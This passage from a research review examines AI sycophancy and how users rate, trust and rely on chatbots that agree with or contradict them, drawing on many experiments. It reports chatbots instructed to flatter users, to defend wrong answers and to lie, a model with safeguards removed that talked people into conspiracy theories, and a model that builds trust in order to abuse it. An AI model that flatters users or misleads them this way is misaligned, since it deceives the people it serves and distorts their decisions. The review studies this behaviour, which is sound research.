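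Then 200 people discussed three policy questions with one of the versions: whether social media companies should moderate content more strongly, whether a four-day week should become standard, and whether governments should ban single-use plastics. On five-point scales, the objective version averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the default. After statistical adjustment, it also scored 0.78 points lower than the default for respect, even though it was instructed to be respectful.

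People rated the more candid chatbot lower than the default, but neither sycophantic version scored significantly better than the default on any of these ratings. In Sun and Wang (2025), people even trusted a complimentary model less when it also shifted to their position.

The raters had argued with the model about plastic bags and working hours, where neither side is entirely right. They had not seen it hold firm or give in on a factual question, so their ratings don't show that people prefer falsehood to truth. Naveed and Fain also point out that their instructions changed the model's manner as well as its willingness to disagree, so either change could have lowered the ratings.

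*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) helps separate the effects of disagreement from those of tone. Its sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots had identical instructions on tone and conversational style and differed only in how they treated the user's views. In its longest study, 1,364 people either had no AI or discussed personal matters with one of the chatbots in 12 sessions over three weeks. The researchers chose topics where the user was considering something that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so an adviser would often have had reason to object.

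People who talked to the sycophantic chatbot felt better afterwards, found it more helpful and felt more understood than people who talked to either alternative. This advantage lasted all three weeks, and there was no sign that people came to value the challenging chatbot more as they got used to it. These results suggest that people object to disagreement itself as well as to how an AI delivers it, though a model that has to find flaws may well sound colder even with the same instructions on tone.

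### Changing minds without winning approval

People often seem to take advice from an AI that contradicts them even though they rate it lower, which would make the lower ratings matter less. In Cheng and colleagues' live conversations, people who had talked to the disapproving chatbot rated themselves about one point less in the right on a seven-point scale than those who had talked to the approving one. They were also about half a point more willing to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising. In the imagined disputes, participants wrote a letter to the other person, and 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one.

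Without a neutral group, these differences could come entirely from flattery making people more stubborn. But the same experiments also show that people can trust a reply more without being more influenced by it. When the researchers attributed a reply to a human instead of an AI, people trusted it more and rated it more highly, but the label made no significant difference to how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends.

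The policy discussions support the same conclusion. Naveed and Fain found no significant difference between the four versions in how often people changed their opinion, although people liked the objective version least.

| Version | Accuracy under pressure | Opinion changed | Opinion grew stronger | Confidence fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 36.1% | 19.0% | 13.9% |
| Default | 59.6% | 37.7% | 28.3% | 3.6% |
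| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 35.7% | 28.0% | 7.0% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 38.9% | 26.4% | 9.7% |

The last three columns give shares of discussions. An opinion grew stronger if it moved away from the neutral point of the scale.

The totals in the "opinion changed" column are similar, but the kind of change differed. With the default version, about three-quarters of the changes made an opinion stronger, and only 9% of all discussions ended with an opinion that had changed without growing stronger, compared with 17% for the objective version. The differences between these raw percentages weren't statistically tested, but people using the objective version don't appear to have stopped listening to it.

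People also didn't ignore the objective version's criticism of their own work. Naveed and Fain had another 198 people draft two emails, such as a complaint about receiving the wrong headphones, and revise them with feedback from one of the versions. Users of the objective version added an average of about 15 words to each draft, compared with 9 for the default version and 7 for the mildly sycophantic version (only the difference between the objective and mildly sycophantic versions was significant). The extra revision didn't produce detectably better emails, as graded by a language model.

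The clearest evidence that a less popular AI can be just as persuasive comes from conversations about conspiracy theories. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), 2,724 Americans discussed a theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, which had instructions to argue either for or against it. People rated the AI more positively when it promoted the theory than when it debunked it, and their trust in AI rose more. But with its safeguards removed, the AI was no better at increasing belief in the theories than at reducing it.

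This is a bad sign for appropriate reliance, because people moved about as far towards falsehood as towards truth. The participants also began undecided, so it isn't a pure test of contradiction. But the same experiments included a case much closer to contradiction, in which the AI talked people into a theory and a corrective conversation then reversed the new belief.

People may even resist an AI's objections less than another person's. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants talked with an AI that tried to change their minds and presented itself as either a person or an AI. When they thought they were talking to an AI, they argued back less and were more open to persuasion. Tomaino's explanation is that people enjoy changing someone's mind but see little point in trying with a machine. Because they don't argue, they don't rehearse the reasons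 for their own view and so don't become more convinced of it.

The effect shrank when the researchers told participants that the AI was open to persuasion, and the AI had no advantage when people received a message they couldn't answer. Tomaino compares an AI with a human opponent, not with an agreeable AI, so people may still respond worse to an AI that contradicts them than to one that agrees. But the experiments are evidence against the idea that people dismiss an objection simply because it comes from a machine.

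### When people do discount contradiction

The best evidence of discounting comes from tasks with right answers. In Lu and Yin's speed-dating experiment, the model was equally accurate for every group. As this view predicts, people who had seen it disagree with them more often were later less willing to take its advice, whether the advice was right or wrong.

*Are we more likely to believe AI when it is wrong?*, an article from the French business school IÉSEG, describes three experiments that suggest when people are likely to discount an AI that contradicts them. People tended to dismiss AI suggestions that contradicted them as long as events matched their expectations, and they often assumed the AI was malfunctioning. They reacted differently when something unexpected disrupted their understanding of the situation.

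This may explain why the conspiracy conversations persuaded people so easily. Those participants were already unsure, and people who are sure have much less reason to listen. If so, people discount contradiction most when they are confidently wrong, which is when they most need it. The student in the debugging study who rejected the chatbot's correction about overfitting fits this pattern.

Users could also discount an AI's disagreement more than its agreement. In the earlier example, a user should become much more confident when a candid AI agrees and much less confident when it disagrees. A user who responded only to the agreement would become increasingly overconfident, even if the AI never flattered them.

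Some evidence, though, suggests that people do lose confidence when an AI challenges them. Naveed and Fain found that confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version and 3.6% of those with the default, but the overall difference between the four versions was not quite significant after correction for multiple tests (*p* = .056). In the three-week study, users of the sycophantic chatbot felt more certain of their views than users of the challenging one, but not significantly more certain than users of the neutral one. Challenge may therefore have lowered certainty more than flattery raised it.

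PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes research with a similar result, in which chatbots questioned people's views on political topics such as gun control. People's views became less extreme and less certain, even though they considered the chatbots highly biased. People don't seem to be as suspicious of chatbots that flatter them. In the first two experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants called the sycophantic AI "objective" or "fair", and they mentioned objectivity about as often as people who had received the disapproving replies.

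In the three-week study, users of the sycophantic chatbot had stronger intentions to act on its advice than users of the neutral or challenging ones. This is hard to interpret as evidence that people discount an AI that contradicts them, because a sycophantic chatbot tends to recommend what the user already wanted to do. Counting those intentions as reliance repeats the mistake of the agreement fraction, which counts people as following advice even when they would have made the same choice without it.

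Most of these experiments can't show whether contradiction leads to appropriate reliance, because they have no correct answers to compare participants' responses with. No one can say whether a participant who became less keen on a four-day week was corrected or misled. Apologizing after a quarrel may be wise, or it may be a mistake if the other person was to blame. In the imagined disputes, the forum's verdict was a rough guide to who was wrong, but the real conflicts had no such guide. The studies do measure approval and changes of belief, and on those measures people dislike contradiction more reliably than they discount it.

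### When people can choose another AI

An experimenter can assign people to a chatbot that contradicts them, but outside the laboratory people can stop using it. Dislike could therefore matter even if they would have taken its advice had they kept using it.

In the three-week study, 84.3% of those with a chatbot completed all 12 sessions, and the dropout rate did not differ significantly between the three chatbots. However, participants received a $10 bonus for completing every session, so this shows only that a challenging AI was not unpleasant enough to make people give up the bonus.

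The same researchers then asked 500 people to talk briefly with three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, in random order, and pick the one they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic chatbot was picked by 54.6%. The reported test statistic implies that between a fifth and a quarter picked the challenging one.

People who chose the sycophantic chatbot were especially likely to say that it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they cited useful advice. This suggests that many people chose the sycophantic chatbot to feel understood, not because they mistook flattery for good advice.

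They may choose differently when they read several pieces of advice side by side. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, showed 121 people eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a close friend's birthday or prepare for a work presentation. A questionnaire on personal values determined which option each person's values favoured. Three AI advisors then replied:

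- One recommended the favoured option and appealed to the person's own values.
- One recommended the favoured option but appealed to a competing value.
- One appealed to the person's own values but recommended the opposite option.

To someone who put friendship above achievement, the dissenting advisor recommended staying home, arguing that caring for a friend also means not overextending yourself. People chose this advisor 40% of the time, the one that agreed with them completely 31%, and the one that agreed for other reasons 29%.

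The preference for dissent was slight, though it seems to contradict the idea that people seek out agreement. Two of the three advisors backed the favoured option, and together they received 60% of the choices, compared with the 67% expected from random picking. Park and colleagues also inferred the favoured option from the questionnaire, so the dissenting advisor may sometimes have recommended what the person wanted to do. Still, the result doesn't fit well with a general aversion to contrary advice. An objection may be easier to accept when it starts from something the person cares about.

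The preference disappeared when participants chose an advisor for new tasks without first seeing how it would handle them. Compared with the earlier choices, the balance between the fully agreeing advisor and the dissenting one shifted 12.9 percentage points towards the agreeing one, leaving no advisor clearly ahead. The share of participants who declined any advisor was 12% when the AI would only give advice and 38% when it would act for them. It makes sense to welcome a second opinion when one still makes the final decision, and to be warier of an advisor that might act on its own opinion.

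If most users prefer flattery, a candid AI could lose much of its benefit when they leave. Suppose that 100 users of the candid AI in the earlier example always take its answer, so they average 80%. If 55 of them switch to an AI that only repeats what they think, those 55 fall back to 60%, and the average for all 100 drops to 69%. That is slightly worse than the 70% they would average with an AI that flattered half the time but kept all its users.

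The calculation is only illustrative, because the 55% comes from brief conversations about personal problems, and people may care less about flattery when they want a program to work. The debugging study provides some evidence for this. Most of the students didn't notice that one chatbot was more sycophantic, and their ratings of the two did not differ significantly. People may dislike contradiction mainly when it concerns their conduct or convictions. If so, an AI that corrects their code would lose far fewer users than one that tells them they treated a relative badly.

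The loss would be greater than calculated if the people who left were the ones who most needed correcting. Park and colleagues found that people with stronger value preferences were more likely to refuse any advisor. When the AI would only give advice, the third of people with the weakest preferences refused in 5% of choices, compared with 17% for the third with the strongest. Because they were refusing every advisor, not just the dissenting one, this is only a hint about who would leave.

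Offering users a choice of personalities would not solve the problem, since more than half would probably choose the sycophantic one for personal advice. Cheng and colleagues doubt that market forces alone will reduce sycophancy, because developers gain from the engagement it brings, and approval ratings can also influence how they train their models. The ratings that Naveed and Fain collected suggest that a developer has little to gain by making an ordinary chatbot more flattering. But a developer that makes its chatbot more candid risks losing users to competitors that don't.

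## The view that contradiction mainly makes an AI look credible

On this view, users who are contradicted by an AI infer that it isn't just trying to please them, as they would with a person who disagreed, and then believe more of everything it tells them, true or false. A founder told by a chatbot that their business plan is weak may be readier to accept what it says next about tax law, although its criticism of the plan is no evidence that it is right about tax.

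If contradiction only made an AI look more credible, people would switch to its answer more often, and the increase would be the same whether the AI was right or wrong. Their final accuracy might rise, but the gap between how often they switched to right answers and how often they switched to wrong ones would stay the same.

### Speakers who argue against their own side

Psychologists had already studied this inference in human speakers. In an experiment that Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken published in 1978, participants read about a small town whose main company had to change how it disposed of its waste. The company could change at once and risk financial trouble, or change gradually and risk permanently polluting the local river. A lawyer running for mayor then argued for protecting the river.

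*Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes two reasons participants had to doubt the lawyer. Participants who knew he had worked with environmental interests thought he was sincere but expected him to have a one-sided view of the facts, which Wood calls a knowledge bias. Those who knew he was addressing environmentalists and businesspeople who depended on tourism suspected him of telling the audience what it wanted to hear, which is a reporting bias. He was more persuasive when he had a background in industry or was speaking to the company's own workers, because neither bias could then explain what he said.

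The explanation draws on two principles from the psychologist Harold Kelley. When a speaker's interests are enough to explain a statement, listeners discount the facts as a reason for it. When the statement goes against those interests, listeners see the facts as a stronger reason for it. They then judge the speaker to be less biased and move further towards the speaker's position.

Contradiction is good evidence against sycophancy, which is a reporting bias, but it is no evidence against a knowledge bias. An AI that doesn't tailor its answers to what the user wants to hear can still be wrong because of errors in what it learned.

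Wood's own experiment gives an idea of the size of the effect. It is also closer to contradiction, because the speaker always opposed the participant's view. The 288 students in the main analysis read two interviews with a fictional student, Jim H. In the first, Jim was strongly for or against unlimited free speech, though a control group learned nothing about his background. In the second, he took the side the participant disagreed with on whether to restrict pornography on campus.

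When Jim's position didn't fit his background, participants were more likely to think that factual evidence had led him to it, and they rated him as more objective. Wood concludes that Jim was also more persuasive when his position was surprising than when it was predictable (one sentence in the thesis reverses this, apparently by mistake). But the overall effect on opinions was not statistically significant in an ordinary two-sided test, and neither version of Jim differed significantly from the one with no known background. Wood describes the effect as large on how participants explained Jim's position, smaller on how biased they thought he was, and smaller still on their opinions.

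Participants also remembered fewer of the surprising Jim's arguments than of the control Jim's. Among those who heard the surprising Jim, the people who thought him least biased remembered the fewest. Wood suggests that once they had good evidence of his honesty, they saw less need to study what he said. This matters for reliance because people catch a credible speaker's mistakes by studying the arguments. Similarly, in the fact-checking experiment described earlier, people who trusted the AI more used the underlying evidence less. In 1975, however, Eagly and Chaiken found that students remembered most from surprising speakers. The topics in that study, such as the job market awaiting graduates, mattered more to the students, so people may let credibility replace scrutiny mainly when they don't much care about the answer.

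### Speakers who admit the other side's points

*Immediate and Delayed Effects of Message Sidedness* explains that people find the source of a two-sided message, such as an advertisement that admits a drawback of the product, more credible than the source of a one-sided message, which mentions only strengths. Researchers usually explain this by noting that an advertiser who cared only about sales would have kept quiet about the drawback. Yet people's attitudes towards the two-sided message itself tend to be less favourable.

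Messages that acknowledge opposing points (two-sided messages) are, on average, about as persuasive as one-sided messages. Across 107 comparisons from O'Keefe's 1999 meta-analysis, involving 20,111 people, the mean correlation between using a two-sided message and persuading the audience was −0.002. The effect in a new setting could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.28 and 0.27, so acknowledging opposing points will sometimes increase persuasion and sometimes reduce it. Messages that mentioned opposing points without answering them were on average slightly less persuasive than one-sided messages.

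Human speakers can therefore gain much credibility without changing many minds. This counts against a strong version of the credibility view, but not decisively, because these experiments measured how persuasive the two-sided message itself was, whereas the worry about AI is that people will believe its later claims too readily.

### What one disagreement tells a user

In the August 2026 essay *I Trust LLMs More When They Tell Me I'm Wrong*, Willems, a chatbot user, describes a conversation in which a model accepted every premise, including ones Willems doubted. Willems trusted it less with every turn and was relieved when it finally rejected a claim. "Agreement is informative only when disagreement is a credible outcome," Willems writes. But Willems treats the objection only as evidence that the model was able and willing to reach a different conclusion, not as proof that the rest of the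 conversation was correct.

The earlier arithmetic shows why both the relief and the caution make sense. Suppose a user is right on 60% of yes-or-no questions and thinks the AI is equally likely to be candid, in which case it is right on 80% of them, or a flatterer that always agrees. When the AI agrees, the user should be 69% sure of the answer. A single objection rules out the flatterer, so from then on the AI's agreement should make the user 86% sure. Its earlier agreements also count as stronger evidence. It can therefore be rational to believe an AI more on every subject after it has objected on one.

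The AI might also be guessing at random. A guesser disagrees with the user half the time, slightly more often than the candid AI does (44%). If the user initially considers all three kinds of AI equally likely, an objection leaves a 47% chance that the AI is candid and competent and a 53% chance that it is guessing. The next time the AI agrees, the user should be only 73% sure that their shared answer is right. The objection itself is 55% likely to be right, compared with 73% if the AI were certainly candid.

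A user who mistakes an AI's independence for competence will therefore trust it too much. Willems makes the related point that AI critics instructed to find flaws find them in both strong and weak proposals, so their objections are as hard to interpret as automatic praise.

In Batista and Griffiths' model, the rational user goes wrong by assuming that the chatbot chose its examples without regard to the user's guess. An occasional objection would give the user a reason to make this assumption, even if the chatbot tailored everything else to please them.

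### Agreement that looks sincere

Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, examined when people see an AI's agreement as genuine. They had 224 Americans discuss driverless cars with a GPT-4o chatbot for about six minutes on average. Every chatbot opened with a neutral overview and asked for the participant's opinion. The adaptive chatbots then argued for the participant's side, while the consistent ones kept giving pros and cons whatever the participant thought. Some chatbots of each kind praised the participant warmly, and the others were neutral and professional.

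Participants rated the chatbot's authenticity by saying, for instance, whether its messages seemed insincere and whether it was pretending in order to please them. Scores are out of seven, and higher scores mean it seemed more authentic.

| Tone | Took the participant's side | Kept giving both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Full of praise | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

The chatbot that praised people and took their side seemed the least authentic. In written comments, 26 of its users were sceptical, and one compared it to a "yes man". Without the praise, a chatbot that took the participant's side seemed more authentic than one that stayed balanced. Sun and Wang suggest that people accept one friendly signal at face value but become suspicious when two come together. If a formal-sounding chatbot comes round to someone's opinion, they may conclude that they argued well. One participant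 thought the chatbot had agreed because his points about driverless cars were good rather than because of its programming.

These results fit poorly with the idea that independence itself makes an AI credible. Averaged over both tones, the consistent chatbots seemed no more authentic than the adaptive ones (*p* = .81). They also irritated people more and led them to find more fault, which lowered people's trust in the chatbots' competence. Apparently, an AI can agree with everything the user says and still seem sincere, as long as it doesn't gush.

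But the evidence is thin. The combined effect of tone and stance was significant (*p* = .033), but judging by the reported standard errors, neither of the two differences in the table would be significant on its own. Participants rated the praising chatbots only 0.16 points more complimentary than the neutral ones, so many may hardly have noticed the praise. And the consistent chatbots gave both sides rather than telling anyone they were wrong, and giving both sides is a weaker sign of independence than contradiction.

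The experiment also can't show whether people relied on wrong advice, because questions about the merits of driverless cars have no single correct answer. Sun and Wang did find that, with a neutral tone, 72.9% of people who began with a positive or negative opinion kept or strengthened it after talking to the adaptive chatbot, compared with 57.1% after talking to the consistent one. This may mean that seemingly sincere agreement entrenches people's views, but most opinions barely changed in any group.

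### Trivia with a chatbot that always agrees

In an earlier experiment, described in *Flattering to Deceive*, Carro (2024) asked 100 people three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. They gave a first answer, consulted a chatbot and then gave a final answer. Half had standard ChatGPT, and half had a custom version instructed to agree with them. Everyone had to use the chatbot for the first question but could ignore it for the other two.

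Carro counted people as demonstrating trust when they used the chatbot and followed its answer. Of the 50 people with standard ChatGPT, 47 (94%) did this on all three questions, compared with 29 of the 50 (58%) with the sycophantic version.

The gap is large, but following the chatbot meant different things in the two groups. The sycophantic chatbot mostly repeated people's own answers, so they could follow it without changing their minds. The same problem makes the agreement fraction a poor measure of reliance. The sycophantic chatbot's answers were also little better than the users' own guesses, so ignoring it was often sensible, and the lower figure may partly reflect appropriate reliance.

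Carro also showed half of each group the correct answer after each question. People's ratings of their trust in language models fell significantly only among those who used the sycophantic version and saw the answers (*p* = .0016, compared with .26 for users of that version who didn't see them). This suggests that much of the loss of trust came from seeing the chatbot's mistakes. Trust rose among users of standard ChatGPT whether or not they saw the answers. Those who didn't see them had no proof that the chatbot was right, so they may have been impressed that it gave its own answers, as the credibility view predicts. But its fluency or detail may equally have impressed them.

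Sixteen people followed the sycophantic chatbot throughout without ever seeing a correct answer, and 15 of them said its responses were neither reliable nor accurate. Twelve attributed this to its tendency to agree with them. They presumably stuck with their answers because they had no better ones, which is another reason not to treat this kind of following as a sign of trust.

Carro excluded 70 of the original 170 participants (41%). Some had not followed the instructions, and others had used a sycophantic chatbot that malfunctioned by prioritizing accuracy. Excluding them could have made the two groups less comparable and the sycophantic chatbot look worse. Carro also acknowledges that the chatbot's agreement was highly exaggerated, so people may have been reacting to its tone as much as to the content of its answers.

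### What an AI advises and how it words the advice

LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy* describes an ongoing MIT project by Sinan Aral, Raphaël Raux and Rui Zuo that distinguishes numerical from verbal sycophancy. An AI is numerically sycophantic if it departs from the facts to bring its answer closer to the user's belief, and verbally sycophantic if it flatters or reassures the user, whatever its answer. Sun and Wang draw a similar distinction between stance and tone.

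The researchers want to know how each kind affects the weight people give to an AI's advice. On a question with a numerical answer, one can measure this weight as how far the user moves toward the advice, divided by the distance between their initial answer and the advice. Suppose a user expects a renovation to cost $100,000, and the AI's honest estimate is $160,000. If the user revises their figure to $118,000, they have moved $18,000 of a possible $60,000 and given the advice a weight of 30%.

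A numerically sycophantic AI might say $130,000. The user would need to give that advice a weight of 60% to reach the same $118,000. Researchers who looked only at the weight would conclude that the sycophantic AI was twice as influential, though both AIs left the user with the same estimate. Verbal sycophancy would leave the advice at $160,000 and could change only how much weight the user gave it.

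Giving advice more weight is better only if the advice is good. If the renovation costs $105,000, the user would have done better to ignore both AIs. The MIT project therefore has a further stage on the quality of people's decisions, which also considers their initial confidence and how far they recognise the sycophancy. The experiment is still under way, and LaMontagne reports no results from it.

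### Why people sometimes trust an agreeable AI more

These findings seem to conflict with the evidence that people trust agreeable AI more. The experiments differ in subject matter, in whether people could see the AI's mistakes, and in how obvious the flattery was.

| Experiment | Subject | Did people see the right answers? | Which AI people trusted more or found more authentic |
|---|---|---|---|
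| Carro | Trivia | Half of them did | Standard ChatGPT |
| Sun and Wang, with praise | Driverless cars | No | The one that gave both sides |
| Sun and Wang, neutral tone | Driverless cars | No | The one that took the user's side |
| Naveed and Fain | Public policy | No | The default, over the "objective" version |
| *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* | The user's own conflict | No | The approving one |

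Part of the explanation is probably that users can discover some mistakes more easily than others. A chatbot that agrees with a wrong date loses credibility once the user learns the right one. But if it wrongly tells someone they were right to quarrel with their sister, they may never find out.

How obvious the flattery is may matter too, since Carro's chatbot was blatant and people in Sun and Wang's experiment were most suspicious of the chatbot that did everything to please. But obviousness seems to affect how much people trust a chatbot more than how much it influences them. The Decoder reports that Cheng and colleagues also varied whether replies about personal conflicts sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like. The style had a moderate effect on people's moral trust in the model, but no significant effect on how much they blamed themselves or how willing they were to make up.

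People may also want different things from an AI when the subject is personal. In the three-week study in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, participants generally preferred to take advice from friends and family than from AI. This preference was 0.37 points weaker, on a seven-point scale, among users of the sycophantic chatbot than among users of the neutral one. Feeling understood accounted for an estimated 59% of the difference, while becoming more certain of their views did not explain it. Users of the sycophantic chatbot seem to have valued it as a confidant, which does not require thinking it especially accurate. Questionnaires about general "trust" may measure either attitude.

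People making decisions don't necessarily favour flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people choices from 30 settings in economics and the social sciences. Participants did not prefer more sycophantic advice. On average, the AI's advice moved them away from their initial leanings, contrary to what the great majority of surveyed experts had predicted. Making the advice more sycophantic weakened this effect. Participants were evidently willing to take advice that didn't simply confirm their first inclination, though moving away from it isn't always an improvement.

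These experiments differ in several ways at once, so comparing them can't show which difference matters most. *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy*, a registered trial, would help because it varies two of these differences independently. Some participants answer questions on mathematics and English usage, while others answer questions on political and social matters that people often get wrong. The researchers also vary when they reveal the correct answers. Participants rate each AI response and separately report how likely they think it is to be correct, with a financial incentive to be accurate, so the trial should be able to distinguish liking an answer from believing it. The registration gives no results.

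### Whether the credibility extends to wrong advice

Lu and Yin's speed-dating experiment comes closest to testing this view directly. Participants who had encountered more disagreement from the model followed less of its advice, whether it was right or wrong. When Pescetelli and Yeung's participants got no feedback on outcomes, they also trusted advisors less if those advisors contradicted them. If people generally took disagreement as a sign of credibility, both experiments should have found the opposite.

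But the participants in these experiments had little reason to suspect flattery. There is no obvious reason why a statistical model's predictions about whether two strangers will want to meet again would be skewed to please the reader. Disagreement from such a model therefore doesn't make it seem more sincere, and may suggest that it is wrong. In the earlier example, if the user knows that the AI is not a flatterer and thinks it equally likely to be competent or guessing, an objection raises the chance that it is guessing from 50% to 53%. If the user expects to be right 90% of the time instead of 60%, the chance rises to 66%.

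When users do suspect flattery, their confidence in their own answers also limits how much credibility an AI gains by objecting. Suppose a user initially thinks that a flatterer, a guesser and a competent AI are equally likely. After one objection, a user who expects to be right 60% of the time should raise the chance that the AI is competent from 33% to 47%. One who expects to be right 90% of the time should raise it only to 34%, because a competent AI would seldom have disagreed with them. Contradiction would then make an AI more credible mainly to people who, like Willems, are unsure of themselves and already suspect it of trying to please.

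Researchers could test the credibility view by repeating Lu and Yin's experiment with a chatbot and warning half the participants that it might flatter them. The chatbot would be equally accurate in every group but contradict some people more than others, and everyone would receive the same mixture of right and wrong advice at the end. If the view is correct, warned participants who had been contradicted more would accept more of the final advice, and the increase would be equally large for right and wrong advice.

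## Whether people learn which contradictions to believe

People might also come to trust an AI because its contradictions turn out to be right. An objection alone suggests that the AI is independent, but someone who later learns that it was right to reject their tax calculation also has evidence that it is competent. If people keep track of such evidence, an AI should gain influence when its contradictions are warranted and lose it when they aren't.

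To learn which contradictions to believe, people have to find out who was right. But they mostly ask an AI about things they don't already know, and the results of financial or career advice may take years to appear, if they ever do.

### Four conversations and a test

The chatbot puzzles described earlier come from the first of four experiments by Jones and colleagues on this question. In it, 123 undergraduates first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic. One asked whether the water in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone takes a rock out of a floating canoe and puts it in the pool. The researchers chose questions that people tend to get wrong, and the students averaged 49%, about what they would have scored by guessing.

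Each student then discussed five of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which was assigned an answer to defend and allowed to lie. The first four conversations covered the two right answers and the two wrong answers that the student felt surest about.

The chatbot contradicted two of these four answers in every group. The always-right chatbot contradicted the two wrong answers, the always-wrong chatbot contradicted the two right ones, and the half-right chatbot contradicted one of each. The share of contradictions that were warranted was therefore 100%, 0% or 50%, while the number stayed the same. Lu and Yin had done the reverse, varying how often their speed-dating model disagreed.

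When the chatbot's contradictions became less truthful, so did its agreements, so the students were learning how truthful it was overall. To isolate the effect of the contradictions, researchers would need a chatbot whose agreements were always truthful, and a different mix of right and wrong answers.

The students saw the correct answer after each conversation. On the last question, where the chatbot always contradicted them, the chatbot that was right half the time persuaded them 80% of the time, compared with 95% for the always-right chatbot and 61% for the always-wrong one. The difference between 95% and 80% was not statistically significant (*p* = .086), but the always-right chatbot shifted students' confidence significantly more than the half-right one did.

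So the students learned from the chatbot's record how often to switch to its answer, but not when to. Those with the always-right chatbot accepted its answer 96% of the time when that answer was false, and the reported totals imply about 94% when it was true. Following an advisor that has been right four times out of four is sensible as long as it stays accurate, but doing so gives no protection when the advisor is wrong or when a model has built up trust in order to abuse it.

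Students with the half-right chatbot may have been more discerning. They accepted 71% of its false answers and, by the same calculation, about 87% of its true ones. Jones and colleagues had predicted something like this, reasoning that an uninformative track record might push people to think about the arguments. But the group had only 44 students, and the researchers are cautious about the result because they found no general advantage for true answers in this experiment.

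The students also couldn't tell why a chatbot kept getting things wrong. They thought the always-wrong chatbot was almost as likely to be making honest mistakes (5.7 out of 7) as to have been deliberately instructed to mislead (5.9).

### The same test without the answers

The second experiment repeated the first with 128 new students but did not show them the correct answers. The chatbot's record then made no detectable difference to how often students switched. They switched on 90% of the last questions if it had always been right, 88% if it had been right half the time and 89% if it had always been wrong.

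Participants had noticed some of the always-wrong chatbot's errors. When contradicted in the first four conversations, they gave way 83% of the time to the always-right chatbot and 53% of the time to the always-wrong one, so they often kept a right answer they felt sure about. Afterwards, they estimated that the always-wrong chatbot had made incorrect statements more often (4.0 out of 7, against 3.0 for the always-right one). Yet on the last question they followed it as readily as the always-right chatbot.

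Jones and colleagues suggest that the students felt sure enough to keep their own answers but not sure enough to conclude that the chatbot was unreliable. The 53% may also be part of the explanation. Without feedback, a student whom the chatbot had just talked out of a right answer could not tell that the contradiction was false, and presumably thought the chatbot had caught a mistake.

### One-line hints and human advisors

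In the third experiment, Jones and colleagues randomly assigned 420 undergraduates to see the correct answers or not, which ruled out the explanation that the first two experiments had drawn different kinds of student. They also made it much harder for the chatbot to change the student's mind on the last question, by using the one that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). The chatbot always argued for the wrong answer, so every switch was a case of over-reliance. Half the students had no conversation and saw only a one-line hint that named an answer as correct.

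The fourth experiment switched to adults recruited online, all of whom saw the correct answers. Their advisor was either GPT-5 or another participant, who received the same instructions to defend a given answer. The 263 people taking advice felt confident about the last question, but only about half of them answered it correctly.

| Advisor | Correct answers shown? | Switched if advisor had always been right | If right half the time | If always wrong |
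|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot (third experiment) | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Chatbot (third experiment) | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| One-line hint (third experiment) | Yes | 25% | not tested | 6% |
| One-line hint (third experiment) | No | 19% | not tested | 16% |
| Chatbot (fourth experiment) | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| Another person (fourth experiment) | Yes | 51% | 45% | not tested |

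Again, the chatbot's track record made a clear difference only when students received feedback. With feedback, students were about three times as likely to abandon a right answer for a chatbot that had always been right as for one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, they were slightly more likely to do so for the chatbot that had always been wrong, but the difference was well within chance.

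Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in chatbots starts high and is lost rather than gained. In the fourth experiment, people accepted 83% of the chatbot's contradictions in the first conversation, and a perfect record raised this only to 90%, which was not a significant increase. But the third experiment suggests that trust can also grow when it starts lower. Among students whose chatbot had always been right, those who saw the correct answers switched 67% of the time, compared with 38% for those who didn't. This 29-point difference is about as large as the 27-point drop from revealing a bad record, which lowered switching from 48% to 21%. An exploratory comparison in the fourth experiment, which evened out the share of true claims, also found a rise, from 74% to 90% (*p* = .041).

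Conversation was much more persuasive than bare hints overall, but a good record increased switching with both, and the size of the increase did not differ significantly. (On the secondary measure, change in confidence, the increase was larger in conversation, but only just significantly.) People evidently don't need rapport, or the impression of a frank personality, to learn from an advisor's successes. They can treat its answer like any other signal that has been right before. This counts somewhat against the view that contradiction earns trust mainly through what it implies about the AI's character.

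Human advisors got almost no benefit from a perfect record, probably partly because many of them didn't understand the answers they were defending. They made false statements in 35% of the conversations in which they argued for the truth, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. One explained that the helium in a balloon "makes it defy gravity". People may give an advisor no credit for a right answer when the explanation is bad. They may also expect a machine to behave more consistently than a person, and so treat its record as a better guide to its future answers.

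In the first conversation, people already gave way to the chatbot more often, accepting 83% of its contradictions and 50% of those from other people. Jones and colleagues report overall rates of 83% for the chatbot and 65% for other people, but these include conversations in which the advisor agreed with the person from the start, so they have the same weakness as the agreement fraction.

### Whether true contradictions are easier to believe

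People wouldn't need a chatbot's track record if they could tell its true contradictions from its false ones by the arguments it gives. To test whether they could, Jones and colleagues pooled 677 contradictions from conversations in which the chatbot's track record was unrelated to whether its contradiction was true. People accepted 81% of the true contradictions and 71% of the false ones, a switching gap of 10 points.

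Almost all of this gap came from confident people. In the fitted model, the gap was about 1 point among people who were 50% confident in their answer and about 17 points among those who were 90% confident. Confident people held out more often when they were right, but still gave way most of the time when they were wrong. This pattern is desirable but weak, since even at 90% confidence, people with the right answer gave it up about 60% of the time.

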